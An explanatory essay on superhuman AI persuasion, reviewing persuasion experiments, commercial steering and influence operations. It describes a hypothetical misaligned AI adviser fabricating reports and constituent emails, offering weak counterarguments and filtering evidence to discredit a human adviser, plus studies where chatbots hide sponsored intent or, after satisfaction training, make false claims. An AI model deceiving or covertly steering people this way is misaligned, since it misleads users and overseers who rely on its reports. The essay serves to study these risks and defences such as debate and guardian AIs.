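# Superhuman AI persuasion and the use of opposed AI systems to protect human judgement

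## What it would mean for AI to mislead people at a superhuman level

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether or not the message is true or fair. Superhuman persuasion means doing this better than the best human persuaders. Researchers worry about AI systems with that ability because people already turn to AI for information and advice on matters they cannot easily check. Some proposed defences set AI systems against each other, so that a person hears both a claim and the objections to it.

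Cody Rushing's *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* (2026) illustrates the worry with a story about a busy politician whose AI adviser has a good record. The politician once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI says that the politician's longtime human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. Over the following month, several sources seem to support the accusation. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work and leaves many of his tasks to an AI. The politician sees a think-tank report, fabricated by the AI, with compelling graphs purporting to show that the adviser's foreign policy advice has been consistently misguided. Emails from constituents flood the inbox, demanding action on the issue he said to ignore. Some are real and some synthetic, and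 algorithms have amplified all of them. When the politician asks for the evidence against the accusation, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments available. All six sources that corroborate the charge lead back in some way to the same AI.

Rushing claims only that a powerful AI could get most people to accept something slightly crazy, such as the adviser's treachery, and says it probably could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. A commenter on the essay objected that human technical advisers already exaggerate the threats in their own fields and bring political biases to the job, and that democracies have survived them. The commenter added that the story depends on the politician deferring to a very competent AI, and hardly at all on the AI's skill at persuading. That is a fair description, but the story still involves persuasion in the sense given above, since the politician's belief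 changes because of what the AI communicates. It shows that an AI's influence can come from its position as well as from its eloquence.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) treats persuasion as the broad category and divides it by how it works. Rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if these hold up when the listener examines them. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses. The paper classes deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as a form of manipulation. Coercion falls outside the scheme because it forcibly restricts a person's options.

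On their account, the process of manipulation always does some harm, because it does not respect the person's ability to decide. Whether it also harms the person's interests depends on whether it works and on what the person then does. A chatbot that frightens someone into a sensible medical check-up harms them only in the first way. The European Union's AI Act is mainly about outcomes. It prohibits certain manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

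Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Many writers on AI stress secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, describes manipulation as often covert, and as most dangerous when people do not fully realise how their judgement is being shaped. But manipulation does not have to be secret, since most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and both are hard to miss. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation but concedes that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, since many exchanges contain both.

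Checking whether a message is true also doesn't show whether it misleads. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or that it has a 10% fatality rate. Both report the same fact, but the Stanford Encyclopedia cites some evidence that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the first. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines "paltering" as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression, as distinct from passively leaving out relevant information or stating falsehoods. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that an AI model produced: "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns". The sentence is true but leaves out the fund's high risks.

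The same thing happens in the politician's story, where the chief of staff may be right that the adviser has been away. A fact-checker who checked each sentence of the month's material would catch the fabricated report but could pass much of the rest. Rushing suspects that AI persuasion will often consist of highlighting some pieces of evidence and ignoring others, though the essay does not argue this at length.

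### Weighing evidence

If every sentence can be true and the whole still mislead, one needs another standard for what a message ought to do to a listener's beliefs. Probability theory supplies one: belief should move by as much as the evidence favours one answer over the other. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false).

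The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the politician initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the adviser is disloyal, which is odds of 1 to 19. The politician then receives a report that is three times as likely to appear if the adviser is disloyal as if he is loyal. The odds become 3 to 19, or about 14%. If six people had investigated separately and each produced a report of that strength, the politician should multiply the original odds by three six times. That gives odds of 729 to 19, or about 97%, and dismissing the adviser would be reasonable.

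But the AI wrote all six reports in the story. If they all express a single judgement by the AI, they count as one report, and the right answer stays at 14%. If the AI is trying to get the adviser removed and would have produced the same material about a loyal man, the evidence is equally likely whether or not the charge is true, so the ratio is 1 and the politician should stay at 5%. A politician who counts the reports as six independent witnesses does the arithmetic correctly but misjudges how likely they would be to appear if the charge were false. That likelihood depends on how the AI selects what to show, which the politician cannot see.

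The rule also counts against blanket distrust, because an official who ignores everything an AI reports will keep a disloyal adviser even when the AI has correctly identified one.

### Grades of persuasive ability

People use "superhuman persuasion" to mean quite different things, as the essay *My brush with superhuman persuasion* complains. The essay also predicts that developers would soon learn to game any strict benchmark for it. In the plain sense of beating skilled humans at a set task, AI is already superhuman at persuasion in text conversation, where Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found it more persuasive than expert persuaders. That is far from mind control, but superhuman persuasion is a matter of degree, so it helps to define some levels.

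In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes offered a set of them. She based the essay heavily on the ideas of Carl Shulman, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, but noted that it did not necessarily represent his views.

The most demanding grade is "highly competent persuasion". In this test, someone from a present-day industrial society talks to an AI with a simulated face for as long as they like. They know beforehand that the AI may be dishonest or manipulative, and that any pictures or footage it shows them could be convincing fakes. The AI meets the standard if there is about an even chance that they come away trusting it more than other sources and that, for the next few days, they would choose to get their information from it, unless some other system talks them out of it. The test measures trust rather than particular beliefs. Barnes reasons that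 an AI doesn't need to convert anyone permanently in one conversation, because it is enough for the person to come back before the effect wears off.

Barnes described two forms of "moderately competent persuasion", both of which work over a longer time. One is a companion, an AI persona tailored to a particular person, who can use it freely. After some months, there is an even chance that the person has formed an emotional bond with it and that it affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, but whoever runs the persona fully controls which opinions it conveys. The other is an assistant that gives correct and useful answers about daily life, where the person can tell whether it is right. As a result, there is an even chance that they come to rely on it more than on their human friends for questions where they cannot tell. They let it summarise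 the news and filter what they see, and become locked in to the product. The politician in Rushing's story has an assistant of this kind.

Barnes estimated the probability that around $100 million of dedicated effort could produce each of these systems at least a year before AI becomes capable of long-range strategic planning. The estimates were 15% for the highest grade and 30% each for the companion and the assistant, and Barnes called the numbers "very made-up". They are not estimates of whether such systems will ever exist.

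Barnes's main reason for doubt was evolutionary. Our ancestors probably gained a good deal from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so there should be few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change what a person does. This fits the effects of political canvassing, which Barnes judged small at best, and the poor record of deliberate attempts at mind control such as the CIA's MKUltra programme. But a canvasser gets only a few minutes with a voter, while a spouse gets years, and AI can make years of personal attention cheap. It also makes practising persuasion cheap. Barnes calculated that at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions.

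A reader who replied to Barnes thought that even the moderate grades set the bar too high. If AI merely doubled the effect of propaganda on its audience and cut the cost of censorship a hundredfold, the reader thought the world would be really dangerous, even though no one would fall for a chatbot. This caution about the scale seems right, because a society can be harmed well before any individual would fail Barnes's tests.

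Relying on AI advice also has benefits, which officials would lose if they refused to listen to trustworthy superhuman advisers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Shulman discussed how such advisers could transform government, and how credible AI advice might have helped the world avoid COVID-19.

### Where the threat could come from

The simplest way this could happen is for people to use AI to persuade others. Campaigns, lobbyists and fundraisers compete to persuade the same people, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the side with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have the stronger case. Fraudsters and propagandists also benefit because AI can hold conversations with their targets, which until now has required large numbers of human workers.

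AI can also learn to mislead when nobody wants it to. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people may rate a pleasing answer above an accurate one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a system has an incentive to change people's beliefs or behaviour if doing so raises its reward in training, whatever its designers intended. The paper adds that models can pick up manipulation by imitating human text that contains it.

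Liang and colleagues measured the effect of such training with a shopping assistant. A user asked for a product with a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest item on offer. When the assistant, a small model, had no information about the feature, it claimed that the item had it in 20.9% of cases before training for user satisfaction and 84.5% after. When it had been told that the feature was missing or unsatisfactory, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The training weakened the link between the model's estimates of the truth and what it asserted more than it damaged the estimates themselves. The incentive does not depend on a model's size, but these were small models, old by now, and the numbers should not be applied to current products.

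Finally, an AI might pursue aims that its developers never meant it to have; researchers call such a system misaligned. Carroll and colleagues speak of intent when a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Aims and intentions in this sense need not imply an inner life. A misaligned system would have particular reason to influence the people who audit it, a danger that Hackenburg and colleagues also raise. Barnes thought that persuasion, as a problem in its own right, was perhaps a tenth the size of the standard problem of misaligned AI, but expected deception to play some part in nearly every scenario in which misalignment ends in catastrophe.

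The AI could have produced the same report and emails for different reasons, and the politician might not be able to tell which. A foreign government might have planted a hidden loyalty in the AI during training. The AI might have detected that the politician already disliked the adviser and supplied evidence to match. Or it might be trying to get the adviser removed because he favours tighter control of AI.

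Two proposed defences would bring in a second AI. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and a person or a weaker AI system judges. In the politician's case, one AI would defend the adviser, and could win by showing the politician that the six sources are really one. A guardian AI works for one person or institution and checks, explains or filters what other AI systems tell them. The politician's guardian would try to find out who wrote the think-tank report and how many of the constituents exist before the politician acted on either.

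## How persuasive AI systems are today

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people rate how far they agree with a statement, discuss it in a text chat with a person or AI trying to change their mind, and then rate it again. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method to compare AI with highly skilled human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They registered the design of each experiment before collecting its data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

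### AI against skilled humans

In the first experiment, each participant rated one of ten statements about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then matched them at random with a human or an AI, without telling them which, and the two typed to each other for up to ten turns. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Some participants instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The researchers compared every persuader against this control group to account for how far ratings drift when nobody is arguing.

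The weakest human persuaders were 132 ordinary people from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. To find better amateurs, the researchers held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people competed over four rounds, and invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted to choose the ten issues that everyone argued about. Tournament winners and debaters competed for a top prize of £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation, which rose with their effect relative to the AI's. A later experiment added 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and received £140 an hour.

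| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 4 days' notice, 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, moved people an average of about 13 points from where they would otherwise have ended on the scale, compared with about 8 points for elite debaters. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

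No individual human did better than the AI average either. The researchers made a separate estimate for each of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments, and the highest was 9.9 points, four below the AI average. That score came from a debater who had been through a coaching programme. The researchers had invited 43 of the debaters back to study the AI, because board-game players have improved by studying the programs that beat them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

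The debaters came back writing messages that were 19% longer and making 54% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which chance could explain, and the AI still led by 4.1. (Against the AI in the same experiment, their gap before coaching had been 6.0 points. The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the AI's results over three experiments.)

The fourth experiment tested whether people would give up money rather than just move a slider on a survey. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. More people in the AI group gave something, and those who gave were more generous.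 The sum was small, and the canvassers had to type, so they might do better in person.

### Volume and speed

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems replied almost instantly with 294 words. To find out how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a restricted AI to the second experiment. It had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write roughly as much as a debater would.

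When researchers limited the length and speed of the AI's responses, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points below the debaters to 1.6 above. Unrestricted AI in the same experiment was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted version. The researchers imposed the restriction at random, so this is much better evidence about the cause than a correlation would be. However, because they limited length and speed together, the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

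They think the explanation is the number of factual claims. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. When they restricted the AI, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice the fall in their ratings of how well it understood them or how enjoyable it was to talk to. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%.

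There are several possible explanations for why making more claims persuades people more, and the experiments cannot distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little to the effect, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person cares about. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Judging by the reported increase, the coached debaters must have made only four or five claims per conversation, against the restricted AI's 12, yet the two were equally persuasive. The restricted AI also kept people talking for longer, 6.4 turns against 4.7, so it probably wrote more in total. Word for word, then, these AI systems do not seem to have argued better than champion debaters, and may have argued slightly worse. When unrestricted, they won because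 they could say much more in the same time. This is little comfort in practice, since nobody who uses an AI to persuade has a reason to slow it down.

### Facts, personal data and training

The experimenters had told their AI systems to concentrate on information because of an earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). That study tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues, to find out which features of a system make it more persuasive.

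To compare strategies, the researchers gave each model one of eight sets of instructions, drawn mostly from research on human persuasion. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known techniques did worse than this basic instruction, including moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

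Giving the models personal data in advance made them only slightly more persuasive, despite the common fear that a system which knows a person's age, politics and opinions will find the argument that works on that person. The researchers tried giving the models people's initial views and their reasons for them, training models on conversations labelled with personal details, and using those details to select each reply. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1. The models without this data were also in conversation with the person and could respond to whatever they said, so the result doesn't show that tailoring an argument to its listener is useless.

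Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers trained them all for conversation in the same way. A tenfold increase in the computation used to build a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Differences in post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

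The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. That seems right in general, but their demonstration depended on a large commercial system, because the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o.

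An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of the models' claims to be more accurate than not. This share tended to fall as the models became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in these settings were inaccurate, against 16% on average.

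The evidence mostly suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying to them. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. False claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims at once. But they don't appear to hurt a persuader's case. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, which is one reason listeners find it hard to check so many claims.

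### Steering shoppers

In political experiments the persuader argues openly for a position, but a shopping assistant's interest is less obvious because the customer has asked for help. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so a shopper with no outside influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

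In one experiment, 22.4% of people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top chose a sponsored book. The figure was 26.8% for people who used a chatbot that listed the sponsored books first but described all the books neutrally, and 61.2% when the researchers instructed the chatbot to steer people towards the sponsored books. The increase therefore came almost entirely from the instruction to persuade, not the chat format. The results did not differ significantly between the five AI models tested.

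They then tried two variations:

| Version of the persuading chatbot | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No warning or label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Warning in advance and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score measures what share of the books a person named as promoted were actually sponsored, and is zero for anyone who noticed no bias. The warning and the labels raised the score, but sales of sponsored books fell so little that the drop could be due to chance. This test is stricter than most persuasion experiments because these shoppers knew the chatbot would be promoting something.

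The chatbot that hid its intent was considerably less influential than the version that didn't. It still got about twice as many people to choose a sponsored book as chance would predict, and only 14.6% of its customers reported any bias. A seller worried about complaints might well prefer it.

To steer customers, the chatbots wrote longer and more enthusiastic descriptions of the sponsored books, and described the others flatly or with caveats. They rarely fabricated claims. Customers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot disparaged or neglected the alternatives more, and this link was stronger than the link with any form of praise for the sponsored book. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves in response to each customer, so the pattern is only a correlation. It does fit the point that true statements can mislead, since a lukewarm description of a rival book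 may contain nothing false.

Tailoring the pitch to the customer was also associated with more sponsored choices, whereas personal data had only a weak effect in the political study. The results are hard to compare because the political study measured the effect of giving a model personal data in advance, while this one observed how chatbots dealt with people who came to them looking for something to read.

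To test whether shoppers had ended up with books they didn't want, the researchers offered everyone $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences between the groups were no larger than chance would produce. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a persuading chatbot. Most people appear to have been content with what the chatbot had sold them. But the books came from lists of readers' favourites, so a sponsored one was probably no worse than the rest, and a wrong choice did little harm. The results could be quite different for a bad pension or an unsuitable medicine.

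### Whether manipulative tactics work

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion, which none of the experiments above was designed to do. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave a view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to the AI, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. The researchers told the AI to use specific manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, while in the other half they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

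Everyone therefore received one-sided material, and the experiment measures what an AI conversation adds to reading it. The conversation added most in finance, where people who had talked to the AI were more likely to change their allocations and to stake a real bonus on the result. On public policy, the AI changed beliefs and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but the experiment found no significant effect on donations. The results for health were weak and mixed. When the AI was not instructed to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had.

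The researchers suggest that safety measures on health topics may have made the AI dull. Participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than in the other areas. The health cards, which were written to look like focus group reviews, were also unusually convincing, so they were harder for the AI to outperform.

In the policy conversations, another AI model checked each reply for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked the persuading model to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet both versions changed people's views on policy about equally. The version asked to manipulate did better on some measures in finance and health, so the tactics may help in some areas, but using more of them did not reliably make the model more persuasive.

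The AI was less likely to succeed in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to succeed where it disparaged other groups or sowed doubt about the person's surroundings. These are again correlations. The AI may, for example, have turned to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

To protect people from manipulation, a developer could train a model to stop using the eight tactics. This would remove some objectionable behaviour, but the developer could not assume that the model had become less persuasive. The commercial experiment also suggests this, because much of the persuasion there came from emphasis and omission, which are not among the eight tactics.

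### How far the results reach

The effects of a single conversation fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their 2026 experiments that September, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policy statements again, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected what they did with it.

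A remaining effect of two points after half a year is small, but persuasion often doesn't need to last that long. A donor gives once, and a voter only has to hold an opinion until polling day. Barnes pointed out that an AI people use every day could also renew its influence before it wore off. These experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or diminish, which probably matters more than the exact size of the first effect.

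The participants had signed up for paid online studies and agreed to have the conversation. Most of the evidence comes from Britain and the United States. When Akbulut and colleagues compared countries, the results from India differed from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, and not always in the same direction. In the 2026 political experiments, the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Participants gave opinions on familiar policy questions, which often have no correct answer, and changing such an opinion is different from convincing a specialist of something false in their own field.

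The text format also favored the AI. The software stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared passages or typing while they waited for a reply, which kept out AI-written text but may have slowed them down. In speech, the AI would lose much of its advantage in volume, because nobody can take in 300 spoken words at once. Rapport might also count for more, although recent studies cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages. The human persuaders were also all strangers, and a doctor or an old friend may be harder for an AI to beat.

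### Influence campaigns in the wild

People in these studies were paid for their attention, but a propagandist has to attract it. The evidence on how well real campaigns do this is less alarming. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind two covert operations that had used ChatGPT, one from Russia and one from Iran. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* gives OpenAI's assessment of both on the Breakout Scale, which grades how far a campaign spreads beyond where it started.

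The Iranian operation's AI-written comments on social media drew little engagement, and OpenAI put them in Category 2. Its articles did much better, and OpenAI put them in Category 4. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 pieces. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, said in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that an Iranian operation would have struggled far more to write convincing articles a few years ago. The AI mainly helped the operators get their articles past editors and into outlets that already had readers.

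The Russian operation reached Category 5, the second-highest level, but it provides little evidence about how persuasive AI is. The operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also asked it to find events they had no part in but could take credit for, which is a good reason to distrust their accounts of their success.

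Other cases look more like the Iranian comments. OpenAI found that most posts from a campaign it called "Tech and Tariffs" and traced to China got little or no observable engagement.

These failures are consistent with the experiments, because a comment under a post differs from a conversation. In the 2025 study, a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Everyone in the study read the message, whereas most people online scroll past comments. OpenAI's evidence is also limited, because it covers only campaigns that the company detected, and counts of likes and replies do not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

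Getting people's attention may become easier for some of those who want to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations have begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Companies that run popular chatbots do not have to look for an audience, because hundreds of millions of people start conversations with general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics.

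## Why careful scepticism may not be enough

Most people in these experiments had no particular reason to be suspicious. Warning them would help, but it may not be enough to protect them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that a language model may be following instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Their views moved about half as much as those of people who had not read it. Telling people which side the AI would take made no significant further difference.

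The AI usually argued against a person's first answer, so some of the movement in both groups may have been ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale. If so, the warning removed more than half of the real effect. But shoppers in the e-book experiment chose almost as many sponsored books after a warning as without one. People who know that an adviser may be biased still don't know which of its claims to doubt. A wary person can still go wrong in at least five ways, and an AI can exploit some of them without saying anything false.

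### Selected evidence

Suppose researchers have run 20 independent studies of a new way of teaching children to read. Each study has a 0.7 chance of favouring the method if it works and a 0.5 chance if it doesn't. Eight of the 20 favour it. A reader initially thinks the method is as likely to work as not. An AI arguing for the method shows the reader those eight studies, describes each accurately and leaves out the other 12.

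A naive reader assumes the eight studies are the only ones that exist. Each is 1.4 times as likely to appear if the method works as if it doesn't (0.7 ÷ 0.5), so the reader multiplies the odds by 1.4 eight times. That gives odds of about 14.8 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

A better-informed reader knows that there were 20 studies and that the AI always shows exactly eight favourable ones if there are at least eight. From the eight studies shown, this reader learns only that at least eight of the 20 were favourable. That would happen 99.9% of the time if the method works and 86.8% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.15, so the reader's belief that the method works rises from 50% to only 53.5%.

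Scepticism works here because the reader knows how many studies there were and how the AI chose among them. Vague suspicion helps much less, since a reader who guesses that the AI has hidden two studies out of ten will reach 87.5% by the same calculation.

Even the informed reader doesn't know what the full set of studies shows. Only eight of the 20 were favourable, when about 14 should have been if the method works and about ten if it doesn't, so the full set counts against the method. A rival could point this out by producing the missing studies. The reader could also work it out alone if the AI always showed every favourable study it had, because the other 12 would then have to be unfavourable. But an AI trying to persuade the reader has no reason to follow that rule, or to disclose which rule it follows.

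### Too many claims to check

The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. If checking each claim takes two minutes, checking all the claims from a 14-minute chat takes more than an hour. Most people would check a few and hope these were typical. Suppose seven of the 37 are inaccurate, which is about the average rate in the 2025 political study. Someone who checks three claims at random has a slightly better than even chance of finding nothing wrong.

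In the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 puzzles, mostly in physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually an AI, and the researchers chose whether it argued for the right answer or a wrong one. The AI advisers made false statements in 94% of conversations when arguing for a wrong answer, but in only 7% when arguing for the right one. Anyone able to check every statement could therefore have judged very reliably which advice to take.

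The participants, however, had at most five minutes for each conversation and could not look anything up. In the one experiment that compared AI with human advisers, the AI produced text almost five times as fast, even though the researchers had built in a delay.

An inaccurate claim reveals less in a political argument, because AI systems make inaccurate claims whichever side they are on. Misleading statements are also harder to spot than false ones. Two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of the puzzle conversations, and they agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature.

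The advisers in these experiments hardly ever misled people with true statements alone. Only 1.4% of conversations contained a misleading statement but no false one. A physics question with a single answer probably leaves few facts that seem to support a wrong one. A persuader who wants to sell a book or discredit an adviser has many more misleading facts to choose from.

### Trust carried over to new questions

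The assistant that Barnes described in *Risks from AI persuasion* gives good answers where people can check them, and people then rely on it where they can't. An experiment by Jones and colleagues comes close to testing this. The AI argued for the right answer to four questions, and after each conversation participants learned that it had been right. On the fifth question it argued for a wrong answer. The researchers had picked a question that the participant had originally answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Even so, 67% of participants switched to the wrong answer.

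When the AI had been wrong on the first four questions, and participants had learned that too, only 21% switched. Feedback therefore protected people from an adviser with a bad record, but not from one that had been right up to that point.

Among the other participants, who received no feedback, 38% switched after an AI had been right four times and 48% after it had been wrong four times, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, the last question was one the participant had felt unsure about, and the AI was right about it half the time. Without feedback, the AI persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones. When surveyed afterwards, participants did say that the AI with the bad record had been wrong more often, but this hadn't affected whether they took the AI's advice.

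So an AI may not have to earn people's trust. In the comparison with human advisers, the AI won 83% of the first disagreements, before anyone had seen how reliable it was, while the humans won 50%. People relied heavily on the AI at first and mostly cut back when feedback showed that it had made mistakes. One exploratory comparison suggests that a good record still helped, raising the AI's success rate from 74% to 90%. A good record made almost no difference to the human advisers' success rate.

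Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slow or missing. The effects of bad financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and some political and historical questions are never settled. Feedback also doesn't reveal why an adviser was wrong. The AI had been instructed to mislead participants, but those who had seen it fail repeatedly thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation. Someone who mistakes deception for ignorance may stop asking that AI about physics but go on trusting it about everything else.

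These figures don't predict how often a specialist would give in. The puzzles were so hard that people in a trial run got only 47% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants had little at stake, and most of those in the first three experiments were young psychology students. Knowing the subject also seems to help people resist. Pooling the experiments, the researchers estimated that, among people who were right, the AI would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also somewhat harder to persuade.

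### Control over the counter-evidence

A careful person who has heard one side of a case asks for the other. The politician in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* does this, but the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find. In the example of the 20 studies, a reader who asked for the missing 12 would be asking the AI that left them out.

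Rushing expects powerful AI advisers to filter much of what officials read, summarising documents and conversations and deciding which messages deserve attention. A rebuttal might then never reach a politician, or might arrive in an uncharitable summary. Rushing imagines someone who is about to lose their job because of the AI's lie, and who walks into the politician's office and demands to be heard. The politician might listen, but would probably treat this as one argument against many on the other side.

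The politician could ask other people, but they may use the same AI, in which case their agreement is no more independent than that of the six sources. Rushing therefore suggests that governments should avoid giving all the copies of one AI a large shared memory, because that memory would make it easier for the copies to keep a story consistent across an office.

Institutions sometimes fail to catch material that an AI has made up. A commenter on Rushing's essay mentioned a case in Britain where police banned Israeli fans from a football match, citing an earlier visit the team had never made. That seems to have been an error, not an attempt to persuade anyone. It came to light because people outside the police could look into it, which they can't do with a private briefing.

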